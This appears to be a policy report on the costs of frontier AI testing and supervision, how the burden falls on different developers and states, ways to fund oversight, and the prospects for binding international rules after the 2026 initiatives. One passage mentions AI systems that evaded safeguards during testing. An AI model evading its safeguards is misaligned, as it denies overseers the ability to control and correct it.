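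*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates the cost of outside testing "with very high uncertainty". An audit at the lowest of its four levels of assurance might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take several weeks to a few months. The next level might cost $1 million or more. The top two, which require continuous access to the developer's systems, could cost several million dollars a year.

The relative cost of a $5 million audit depends on the model. Belfield cites an estimate of $41 million for GPT-4's training run, and a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive of about $1 billion for frontier models in training in 2024. The audit would add 12 percent to the cost of GPT-4's training run, but only 0.5 percent to that of a $1 billion run.

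Audit fees leave out the computing power that safety tests use. While chips are running a test, they cannot serve customers or train the next model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) argues that if a laboratory keeps chips for research when customers would pay to use them, it must value that research more than the lost revenue. If so, the rental price of the chips would understate what a long test costs the laboratory.

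Developers would do some safety work without any law. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* matched each safety measure in the Code's third draft with practices that over a dozen companies had already described publicly. If a developer spends €20 million a year on safety work and would have spent €15 million anyway, the law costs it only €5 million a year. A competitor that had done nothing would pay the full €20 million and lose the price advantage it had gained by not spending on safety.

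Security costs are hard to estimate because developers would want to protect their models from theft even without the rules, and they don't publish what they spend on it. Estimating the cost of delays and lost sales requires knowing when a company would have launched a product without the rules, which outsiders can only guess. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the Washington think tank AEI, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed, which suggests that little real data exists.

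### What supervision costs

The UK AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, has the clearer accounts. DSIT (2025), the British technology ministry, budgeted £66 million (about €75 million) for it in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no period, but spread over three years the money would raise the institute's yearly funding to about £100 million. The trade association techUK says in *Budget Bytes* that it had asked for more money for the institute. In Britain, taxpayers fund the public testing expertise that companies benefit from.

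The cost of the AI Office is harder to estimate. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts its funding at €46.5 million, less than half of the British institute's initial £100 million, but the two sums may not cover the same period. *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024) reports that the Commission planned to take the money from an existing EU programme for digital technology, and that member states questioned this. The EU may therefore have left some other digital projects unfunded.

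Counts of the AI Office's staff range from about 125 to more than 140. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen gave the higher figure to a member of the European Parliament and said more than 40 of those staff were in the AI safety unit. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began.

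Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the EU's rigid pay scales slow recruitment because private AI companies pay far more. The total salary bill is probably not the main obstacle. Even at €200,000 each, including overheads, the 160 supervisors that Pour Demain recommends would cost €32 million a year, very little compared with the revenue of the companies they supervise. A bloc that sets up its own institute should let it pay specialists outside the normal civil service scale.

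The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, a similar order of magnitude. The California Legislature's analysis of S.B. 53 described the cost of enforcing the whistleblower rules only as "unknown but potentially significant".

### How the burden differs between developers

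Suppose a set of duties costs every developer €5 million a year.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | €10 billion | €100 million |
| Profit before fixed costs, at a 40 percent margin | €4 billion | €40 million |
| Duties as a share of revenue | 0.05 percent | 5 percent |
| Duties as a share of that profit | 0.125 percent | 12.5 percent |

The small developer's burden is proportionally 100 times heavier. It would have to raise prices by about 5 percent to recover the cost from customers, while the large developer could absorb the cost without anyone noticing.

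The largest American companies therefore pay the most in total but the least relative to their size. They already employ safety teams and lawyers, and they can use one test report in several jurisdictions. A delay costs them more than paperwork does because they lose so much revenue each week.

For a model with systemic risk, a European developer such as Mistral has to follow the same rules in Europe as its American competitors. This works in its favour, but it probably has less revenue to cover the cost of compliance.

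An open-weight developer has fewer ways to recover what it spends on testing. Anyone can download the model and sell services built on it, so competitors share the benefit of tests they did not pay for. The tests also cost more if they include retraining the model. A company like Meta can pay for them from its advertising income, but a university consortium or a start-up may have no such income. If a bloc wants capable open-weight models from smaller developers, it could fund the tests publicly.

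A small firm that adapts someone else's model rarely takes on the heavier duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. The firm also benefits from the documentation that developers must give to companies that build on their models. Its main risk is that the regulator withdraws the model its product depends on.

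Legislators can also choose who in the supply chain bears the cost. CSIS points out that S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on developers, while the vetoed S.B. 1047 would also have covered auditors and companies that supply computing power.

### Whether the rules protect incumbents

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it protects established companies. A fixed cost deters newcomers more than it deters established companies. Established companies can also afford to take part in every consultation, and may steer the rules towards practices they already follow.

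Supporters reply that thresholds, such as the EU's computing-power threshold and California's $500 million revenue test, spare small firms the heavier duties. New York has since replaced its computing-power test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Safety duties under the EU AI Act fall mostly on companies that can afford them. A company that trains a model above the Act's threshold has usually spent tens of millions of euros on computing, so it can pay for an audit even if it has few customers yet. Paperwork is more likely to burden smaller companies, because the Act requires some of it from every developer of a general-purpose model. In August 2026, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies about missing training-data summaries, and only a handful of companies are at the frontier.

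A revenue threshold can also discourage growth. If the additional duties above $500 million cost $5 million a year, a developer that raised its revenue from $495 million to $505 million, at a margin of 40 percent, would earn another $4 million but spend $5 million on compliance, leaving it $1 million worse off. Few companies growing fast enough to reach the frontier would stop growing to avoid that loss, but legislators can remove the problem by phasing in the duties as revenue rises from, say, $300 million to $700 million.

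Penalties can favour incumbents more clearly than compliance costs do. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists maximum fines of $1 million per violation in California, and in New York of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion. The EU's cap of 3 percent of turnover avoids this disparity for the largest developers because it rises with their turnover.

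Thresholds weaken but do not defeat the argument that binding standards favor incumbents. The most exposed are mid-sized companies with models large enough to trigger the full duties but too little revenue to spread the cost. A cheap, quick public evaluation would help these companies more than an exemption, which would leave a dangerous model untested.

### Hosts, buyers and bystanders

A state that hosts developers has the most to lose economically. The Legislative Analyst's Office warned that California's proposed commission might lead companies to change their research or investment decisions, which would affect tax revenue, though it called this uncertain. A host state can also end up supervising companies on behalf of other states. Irish taxpayers, for example, fund a data protection authority whose work protects people in all member states. It received 11,091 new cases in the year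 covered by Euronews (2025) and had raised its staff from 213 to 251. Central supervision, as in the AI Act, relieves the host of this burden but also reduces its influence.

A state that only buys models has no laboratories to lose, but it contributes to the common budget, pays slightly higher prices and sometimes gets models later. It can also be harmed by models it had no part in making. In October 2026, governments and companies around the world hurriedly shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

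States without testing skills gain the most from pooling their testing, because a laboratory costs much the same in a small country as in a large one. The £66 million for Britain's institute comes to about £1 per inhabitant. A country of 5 million people that built an identical institute would pay about £13 per inhabitant, and might still fail to recruit the staff. *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), a Paris Peace Forum note by Yoshua Bengio and others, makes a similar case for building models jointly. It argues that countries without advanced models or the hardware to train them will have to choose between "dependence and weakness", and calls for them to pool computing, data and talent. Joint testing would cost far less than joint development, but it would not end these countries' dependence.

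States outside the bloc get some of the safety benefits without sharing the costs, as long as developers sell them the same tested model.

| Group | What it pays | What it gains | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest American developers | Full duties; costly delays | One recognised way to prove compliance; fewer new competitors | Small gain or loss |
| European frontier developer | Full duties on a smaller revenue | Competitors with the same duties; possibly more trust from buyers | Uncertain |
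| Open-weight developer | Full duties above the threshold; deeper tests | Reputation, but little direct income | Probable loss without public help |
| Small firm adapting a model | Some paperwork; passed-on costs; risk of a withdrawal | Better information about the model | Gain if access continues |
| Host state | Possible loss of investment and tax | Its share of the safety; more say over the rules | Possible loss |
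| State that only buys models | Budget share; some later launches | Safety, with no laboratories at risk | Gain if delays are short |
| State without testing skills | A small contribution | Test results it could not produce | Clear gain |
| State outside the bloc | Almost nothing | Safer models, but no detailed results | Gain |

These judgements assume that the rules make models safer. If the rules produce only documents, the consultants who write them still benefit, but almost everyone else in the table loses.

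### The break-even calculation

Take a programme that costs €500 million a year, counting public supervision, developers' compliance and delays. That is a little over €1 for each person in the EU. Set it against a single catastrophe that would cost the bloc €500 billion, somewhat less than 3 percent of the EU's yearly output. The programme pays for itself if:

reduction in yearly probability × €500 billion ≥ €500 million

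The required reduction is 0.1 percentage points, so cutting the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would be enough.

| Loss from the catastrophe | Reduction needed each year |
|---|---|
| €5 trillion | 0.01 percentage points |
| €500 billion | 0.1 percentage points |
| €50 billion | 1 percentage point |
| €1 billion | 50 percentage points |

The last row is close to the $1 billion damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. If no larger disaster were possible, the programme would have to prevent one of that size every two years.

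Whether a reduction of 0.1 points is modest depends on the starting risk. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is only 0.05 percent, even a programme that removed the danger entirely would not break even. The required reduction would fall to 0.06 points if the same rules also prevented €200 million a year in ordinary break-ins and fraud, because preventing catastrophe would then have to justify only the other €300 million.

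Nobody can now measure whether a programme achieves this. Disasters are too rare for a count of them to show it. Researchers would need roughly 150,000 years of observation with the programme, and as many without it, to distinguish a yearly risk of 1 percent from one of 0.9 percent at the usual statistical standards. Models change every few months, so even a few years of data would describe products that no longer exist. Researchers also cannot compare Europe under the rules with Europe without them over the same period.

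Engineers in other industries get around this by estimating the failure rate of each part and combining the results. The inputs for such a calculation are missing for frontier AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation and nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical risk thresholds. It adds that outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because there are no standard external audits. Even if a test shows that a model can help with a virus, it cannot show how many people would try, how many would succeed and how many the police would stop.

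A government can still use the calculation to see which assumptions would justify the programme. If its experts put the yearly risk at about 1 percent and think good testing would prevent a tenth of it, the programme is worth the money. If they think testing would prevent only a hundredth, the programme is worth the money only if the loss would be ten times larger. The regulator could also publish what it can measure, such as how many serious faults its testers found before release and how many the developers repaired. If the testers found none in several years, the programme would be hard to defend unless incident reports showed none either.

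### Ways to share the bill

A bloc can charge developers for the cost of supervising their models. California's proposed commission would have relied mainly on fees, assessments and penalties. The EU already charges very large online platforms for their supervision under the Digital Services Act, with fees capped at 0.05 percent of worldwide net income. A cap based on net income would be a mistake for AI, because a developer that spends everything it earns on computing would pay nothing.

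A levy on developers' sales in the bloc works better than splitting the cost of supervision equally. If supervision costs €100 million and the developers it covers sell €20 billion of services there, the rate is 0.5 percent. A developer with sales of €8 billion pays €40 million, and one with €20 million pays €100,000. An equal split among ten developers would cost each €10 million, half of the smaller developer's sales. Developers may pass the levy on to customers, but at this rate prices would hardly change.

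A regulator funded by fees could lose much of its budget if one large developer left the market, and it might hesitate to drive a big payer away. A reserve fund and a fixed multi-year budget would reduce both problems. Penalties are a worse source of income because they are unpredictable and give the regulator a financial reason to impose them. In EU competition cases, fines go into the general EU budget rather than to the regulator. Developers can also contribute in kind, as OpenAI and Anthropic are doing with up to £200 million in model credits for Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory, according to HM Treasury. The credits save public money, but a testing institute that relied on such gifts would depend on the companies it examined.

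Governments could instead contribute according to national income. If the EU's members split a €100 million bill this way, Germany would pay about €24 million and Malta about €100,000, while equal shares would cost each of the 27 members €3.7 million. Contributions based on income give the institute a steadier budget, and they suit work that benefits everyone, such as research on test methods. But governments can cut their payments in a budget crisis, and the largest contributors may expect more control.

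Poorer members need access to tests more than they need cash. A joint institute could test each model once and give every member the full results, and lower-income states could contribute staff, whom the institute would train. The International Atomic Energy Agency follows a related principle by charging poorer members a reduced share of its inspection costs. The best funding mix for an AI bloc is probably a sales levy for supervising particular models and income-based contributions for the joint institute, with equal access to its results. Without equal access, poorer members would be paying for information that only richer members could use.

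### Whether strict rules slow Europe

According to one of two competing accounts of the economic effect, strict rules make Europe slower and poorer because companies spend money on compliance that competitors elsewhere spend on research, new models arrive late, and founders move to places with less oversight. The US government has opposed international AI rules on the ground that they hinder innovation. European enforcement can also bring retaliation. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google in July 2026 under its digital competition law, President Trump warned of "a very big price". If he responded with tariffs, part of the cost would fall on industries outside the dispute, such as carmaking and farming.

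Others argue that the rules help European companies. Virkkunen says that good regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026) and that the Act gives innovators legal certainty (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Uuk also reports the claim, made in the open letter of November 2026, that full enforcement would benefit European companies. Such benefits are plausible, since a hospital may buy an AI product sooner if a competent body has examined the underlying model, and small software firms suffer when a model escapes. After the Hugging Face attack, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with "silence".

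Neither side has good evidence yet. The Commission is defending its own law, the signatories of the letter want more enforcement, and American officials are protecting American companies. Researchers could compare launch dates, investment and adoption before and after August 2026, but a few months of data cannot separate the Act's effects from those of other changes that year.

If testing and paperwork cost around 1 percent of the investment in a frontier model, as published figures suggest, they cannot explain why Europe has so few frontier developers. The case against strict rules must then depend on delay, uncertainty and retaliation. Delay matters most because far more European companies use frontier models than build them, and a week's wait for a new model affects all the users. EU law sets no waiting period before release, so its obligations for frontier models should cause these companies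 little delay. A bloc that added a two-month review would bear a much larger economic cost, and would need stronger evidence that the review prevents harm.

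## Prospects for adoption

The EU is the only bloc with rules on frontier models in force, but at least five other regional organisations could in principle adopt them. How far each could go depends on whether it can bind members that want to delay, and whether anyone in the region can test frontier models.

### Six organisations compared

| Organisation | Power to bind members | Current AI text | Legal force | Testing capacity |
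|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and associated states | Passes most laws by majority vote; they apply directly in 27 countries, and in three more once a joint committee adopts them | AI Act | Binding and enforceable | AI Office and a few national institutes |
| Council of Europe | Only through treaties that each state ratifies | AI convention of 2024 | Not yet in force | None of its own |
| ASEAN | Consensus, then ratification by each state | Guide on AI governance and ethics (2024); digital economy agreement | Guide voluntary; agreement binds only after ratification | Singapore's institute |
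| African Union | Its summit can take binding decisions but seldom enforces them; treaties need ratification | Continental AI Strategy (2024) | Not binding | Very little, though Kenya belongs to the international testing network |
| Gulf Cooperation Council | Unanimous decisions, which each state carries out | Ethical guidance | Not binding | No joint institute, but large data centres and some developers |
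| Mercosur | Consensus; a rule normally takes effect only after every member has put it into national law | Political declarations | Not binding | No joint institute |

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway adopt the EU's single-market laws one at a time and have no vote on their content. Norway's government consulted the public in 2025 on a law to apply the EU's AI Act there. Switzerland is outside this arrangement. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and adapt Swiss law mostly sector by sector, without copying the Act.

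The Council of Europe can't oblige any government to ratify its treaties. Its AI convention had 13 signatories when Canada and Japan joined in February 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By October 2026 it had 21, but only the EU had ratified it. Canada's list of signatories includes no individual EU country, because the EU signed for all 27. The convention still needs three ratifications from Council of Europe members, which will therefore have to come from the 19 members outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, Norway or Ukraine.

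ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement would be its first binding text to deal with AI at any length. Governments began negotiating it in 2023, and in October 2025 ministers announced that they had substantially concluded the talks and planned to sign in 2026. ASEAN's earlier agreement on electronic commerce took almost three years from signature in January 2019 to entry into force in December 2021. At that pace, the new agreement would apply from about 2029. The agreement is unlikely to require tests of frontier models, since the negotiating plan listed AI among "emerging topics" for cooperation.

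Singapore could supply the testing. Its AI Safety Institute develops evaluation tools and common best practices, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Singapore is also ahead of its neighbours politically. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* calls it the only Asian country behind the September 2026 call on frontier AI. This description omits the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, but it suggests that no other ASEAN government had signed at the launch.

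The African Union's record with treaties is discouraging. Its Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection, adopted in June 2014, needed only 15 ratifications from 55 members but did not enter into force until June 2023. In Mercosur, every member has to wait for the slowest parliament. The Gulf states have the money and computing power to build a testing institute quickly, and their joint standards organisation already writes common product rules. However, their data centres depend on American chips, so they would be cautious about rules that the US government opposes.

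### What governments declared in 2026

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) praises the technology's potential, then discusses AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards during testing.

Reports differ on how many signed. Hindustan Times counts 22 leaders, The Straits Times 20 countries and the EU, and DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman* 22 states. The first two counts are consistent, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, making 21 leaders from 20 countries, and Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission was the 22nd. DCNews probably counted leaders as states. The version that the Dutch government published a day later had 21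 countries and the Commission, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, so another country had apparently joined. France, the United Kingdom, Japan and India had not signed by then.

The signatories want mandatory testing before release, common standards and shared incident reports. They ask UN members only to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards and verify compliance. According to DCNews, Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea merely because the UN was involved.

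Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports a similar appeal by Türkiye's president and mentions no draft text from either country. A framework convention sets out principles and institutions first and leaves the precise duties for later. Governments signed the UN's framework convention on climate change in 1992, but the first binding emission targets, in the Kyoto Protocol, did not enter into force until 2005.

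Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a Technology Stability Board, a global body to help set rules and limits, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board coordinates financial regulators and reviews their work, but its charter creates no legal obligations. A similar board for AI could agree on standards fairly quickly, though each government would have to write them into its own law.

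France used its 2026 G7 presidency to seek a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026) reports that the digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, raised the idea without success at ministerial meetings in September and October. After the second meeting, on 20 October, France published its own summary that mentioned considering such a group, but the other governments had not approved it as a joint statement.

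On 9 November Macron launched the Paris Call with a smaller group. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with the signatories' "common responsibility" for building safe AI. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which relays the Canadian government's list, names the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Global News adds Japan, probably because the Japanese prime minister took part in the meeting. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the British prime minister and the US Treasury secretary also took part, but neither country is on the Canadian list.

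The Paris Call is more detailed than the September appeal. According to ABC Color, developers promise to disclose known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and to set up ways to interrupt a model's operation. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Everyone is to help build a public repository of test results that are safe to publish. Outside evaluation and incident reporting are hardly new to the companies that had already signed the EU's Code of Practice. The repository could be more useful, because smaller governments could compare models without running their own tests.

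None of this is enforceable. The French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, 2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up.

The White House accord of 29 September has the same weakness, and no foreign government took part in it. Google and Meta signed it, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that they did not sign the Paris Call.

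| Initiative | Backers | Promise or proposal | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Mandatory testing, common standards, shared incident reports | National laws or a negotiated treaty |
| UN framework convention, 26 September | Singapore | Explore a treaty on safeguards | A UN mandate, a draft and ratifications |
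| White House accord, 29 September | United States and six companies | Internal controls and outside audits | An act of Congress, or contracts with penalties |
| G7 testing group, September and October | France | Joint tests and incident sharing | American consent, then a treaty or national laws |
| Technology Stability Board | Canada | A body to help set rules and limits | A founding agreement and national laws |
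| Paris Call, 9 November | Six governments and ten companies | Common evaluation, early warnings, ways to interrupt models | EU and national laws |

### The American position

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI, according to reporter.gr. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the next day that rapid progress was no reason to restrict AI through new global governance structures.

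The administration gave more practical reasons for refusing the G7 group. A White House official told Politico that the French proposal was vague and could create unnecessary bureaucracy, according to UA.News. Le Hénanff said Washington wanted to follow its own approach and had asked the other six governments to wait for the results of its assessment. The objection about vagueness is fair, since the public summary leaves out which models the group would test and who would give it access. But the administration could have proposed clearer terms if vagueness were its only objection.

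US officials met their Chinese counterparts on 20 September and pledged further discussions on AI safety, The Straits Times reports. American diplomats may therefore accept a hotline or a narrow exchange of information while refusing a body that sets common rules.

American developers are more open to such a body. At the G7 summit in June, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international forum with "globally accepted standards for testing", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). At the UN in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to reporter.gr. Their support helps a bloc because a willing company can give foreign testers access without waiting for a treaty. However, the company's government can forbid that access, as the export controls of June showed.

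The midterm elections of 3 November barely changed the prospects of a treaty with the United States. The president decides whether to send a treaty to the Senate, where two-thirds of senators must approve it. Europeans kept up the pressure that month through the Commission's further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, the Paris Call, and the open letter urging full use of the AI Act. The Commission's questions carried legal weight, but only under existing law.

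### Four routes to binding rules

| Route | States needed | Main obstacle | Realistic duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use of EU law | None beyond the EU | Too few investigators, and doubt about unreleased models | Months for an order, about two years for a fine |
| Recognition pacts | The EU and one partner at a time | Few partners require tests by law | Two to four years each |
| Treaty among middle powers | The EU and several other large markets, above all Japan and India | Dependence on American models, and disagreement about regulation | Three to five years |
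| Protocol to the Council of Europe's AI convention | Probably five or more ratifying parties | The convention itself is not in force | Five to seven years |

Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch argues that negotiating a worldwide agreement takes years, while developers carry on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says the authorities could already hold developers responsible under European law and laws against hacking. He is right about the timing. Within months, the Commission could order a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation supported it. Fines take longer. The Commission opened its Digital Services Act case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. At that pace, a similar AI case opened in early 2027 would end in early 2029.

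Spielkamp also wants executives to face prison, which the AI Act does not provide for. Enforcement also cannot settle every doubt about whether the Act covers models under test. The EU could amend the Act to cover them explicitly, which might take one to two years. The Omnibus took eight months under an urgent deadline, while the original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. American trade threats may slow the Commission, but this is the only route that does not require a foreign parliament to act.

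South Korea is probably the EU's easiest first partner for a mutual recognition agreement, because its AI Basic Act already obliges developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks. The Act's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so the two sides would have to recognise each other's tests without trying to agree on which models need them. Britain has a stronger testing institute but no law requiring developers to use it, and Japan's 2025 AI law also leaves testing voluntary. The EU could accept British and Japanese test reports as evidence, but neither country places an equivalent duty on developers that the EU could recognise in return.

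Earlier agreements suggest how long mutual recognition can take. The EU and Japan began talks on recognising each other's data protection rules in January 2017 and finished two years later. The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States included inspections of medicine factories, but regulators did not begin to rely on each other's inspections until November 2017, after years of checking whether the other side's inspectors were good enough. AI institutes that already test together should need less time than the medicine regulators did, though two years would still be quick.

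Less formal arrangements can start sooner. The AI Office and Singapore signed one on AI safety in November 2024. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), ministers agreed in March to explore collaboration on frontier models with safety as a design principle. Such arrangements don't require partners to accept each other's tests, but they let officials compare methods before anyone has to rely on the results.

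California would be the most valuable partner, because many leading developers work there. An American state can't conclude a treaty, but California's carbon market has been linked with Quebec's since 2014. In 2020 a federal court rejected the Trump administration's claim that the arrangement was unconstitutional. California and the EU could try a similar arrangement for incident reports, unless Congress overrode the state's law.

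The best precedent for an AI treaty among middle powers is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Canada invited governments to negotiate it in October 1996, 122 states signed it fourteen months later, and it entered into force in March 1999, all without the United States, Russia or China. If governments started work on an AI treaty at the Geneva AI summit in June 2027 and kept the same pace, it would enter into force in November 2029.

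Three to five years from the start of negotiations seems a realistic timetable for a binding agreement among middle powers, and a shorter one is optimistic. If talks began in Geneva in 2027, that would mean an agreement between 2030 and 2032. A government that joins a land mine ban can destroy its own mines without anyone's permission, but most middle powers would be regulating AI models that they neither own nor host. They also disagree about how much to regulate. Japan and India have the largest economies outside the EU in the coalition that Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed, and neither had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call by 22 September. Without them, the group would offer developers a much smaller market.

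Under EU law, only the Union can conclude a treaty that could affect common EU rules. Finland, France and the Netherlands could sign the Paris Call because it is political, but they could not turn its evaluation rules into a binding treaty on their own. The Commission would need a mandate from the Council to negotiate, and the European Parliament would normally have to consent to the result. This process would slow the talks, but the treaty would cover all 27 member states at once.

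*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a more demanding treaty. For models above a compute threshold, a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Middle powers could require the audits as a condition of sale, but they could not enforce a pause on a laboratory in California without the United States.

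Governments could add precise duties on frontier models to the Council of Europe's AI convention through a protocol. Ratification could take a long time, as it did for the Council's earlier technology treaties.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 on data protection | January 1981 | October 1985 | 4 years 8 months |
| Budapest Convention on cybercrime | November 2001 | July 2004 | 2 years 7 months |
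| Protocol to the Budapest Convention on racist material | January 2003 | March 2006 | 3 years 1 month |
| Protocol modernising Convention 108 | October 2018 | Not in force seven years later | — |
| AI convention | September 2024 | Not in force by December 2026 | — |

The AI convention would enter into force in April 2027 at the Budapest Convention's pace, and in May 2029 at Convention 108's. The earlier date would require the fifth ratification to arrive in December 2026, because the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Four of the five ratifications are still missing.

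A protocol would add years. The AI convention took about two years to negotiate. If talks on a protocol began in early 2027 and took as long, governments could sign it in early 2029, and it would enter into force between late 2031 and late 2033. The date would also depend on how many ratifications the protocol required. Convention 108 and the Budapest Convention each needed five, but the protocol modernising Convention 108 needs 38 to enter into force even partially.

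The United States would be a difficult participant. It has signed the AI convention and so could take part in talks on a protocol, where it might weaken the text and then decline to ratify. It did ratify the Budapest Convention, nearly five years after signing. The other parties could go ahead without its agreement, but some would hesitate.

The Budapest Convention is another possible starting point. It is in force and its parties include the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia. Because it deals with crime, a protocol could help investigators obtain a developer's logs after an AI agent hacked a hospital, but a duty to test models before release would fit poorly.

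### Whether agreement needs a crisis

Many officials and researchers suspect that governments will accept strict common rules only after a disaster. The response to the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 26 April 1986 supports this view. Five months later, governments adopted a convention obliging states to notify one another of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. It entered into force that October, far faster than any of the treaties above. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject in 1985, so the negotiators had something to build on.

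Covid-19, by contrast, made the need for cooperation obvious without settling who should give up what. The disease killed millions of people, yet governments adopted the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. Even then, they left one of the hardest questions, how to share samples of dangerous germs and the resulting vaccines, for a later annex. The United States had withdrawn from the negotiations.

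The AI break-ins of 2026 were much smaller, but they offer some evidence about the crisis theory. Within four months of the attack on Hugging Face, governments and companies produced the Finnish-Norwegian call, the White House accord and the Paris Call, but none created a legal duty. The theory's supporters can reply that nobody died. But fear can also drive governments apart, as when American officials responded to a suspected flaw in Anthropic's Fable 5 by cutting off all foreign users.

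The alternative view is that partial arrangements can grow. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks. By the end of 2025, the EU's Code included that commitment and California's S.B. 53 made it a legal duty. Legislators might have required it anyway, but companies found it harder to call a practice unworkable after promising to follow it. The Budapest Convention also grew, from the five ratifications it needed to take effect in 2004 to about 80 parties two decades later.

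Partial arrangements can also stall, as the protocol to Convention 108 has, or give governments an excuse to postpone legislation. Martin-Bariteau's objection to the Paris Call is strongest here, because a public repository of test results could look like supervision even if nobody acted on the results.

The crisis theory is probably right about a treaty that includes the United States, at least under the present administration. It is less convincing for EU enforcement and recognition pacts, which need fewer governments and no change in US policy. Work on these would also help if a disaster came. Governments in a hurry tend to adopt whatever text is ready, and a text that institutes had already used would be safer than one ministers wrote in a week.

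### The calendar for 2027

The United Kingdom takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promises to put AI at the top of the agenda and seek a "Manchester Compact". He wants agreement that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should be able to check their work, and that AI should serve the public and stay out of the wrong hands. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's meeting in Miami.

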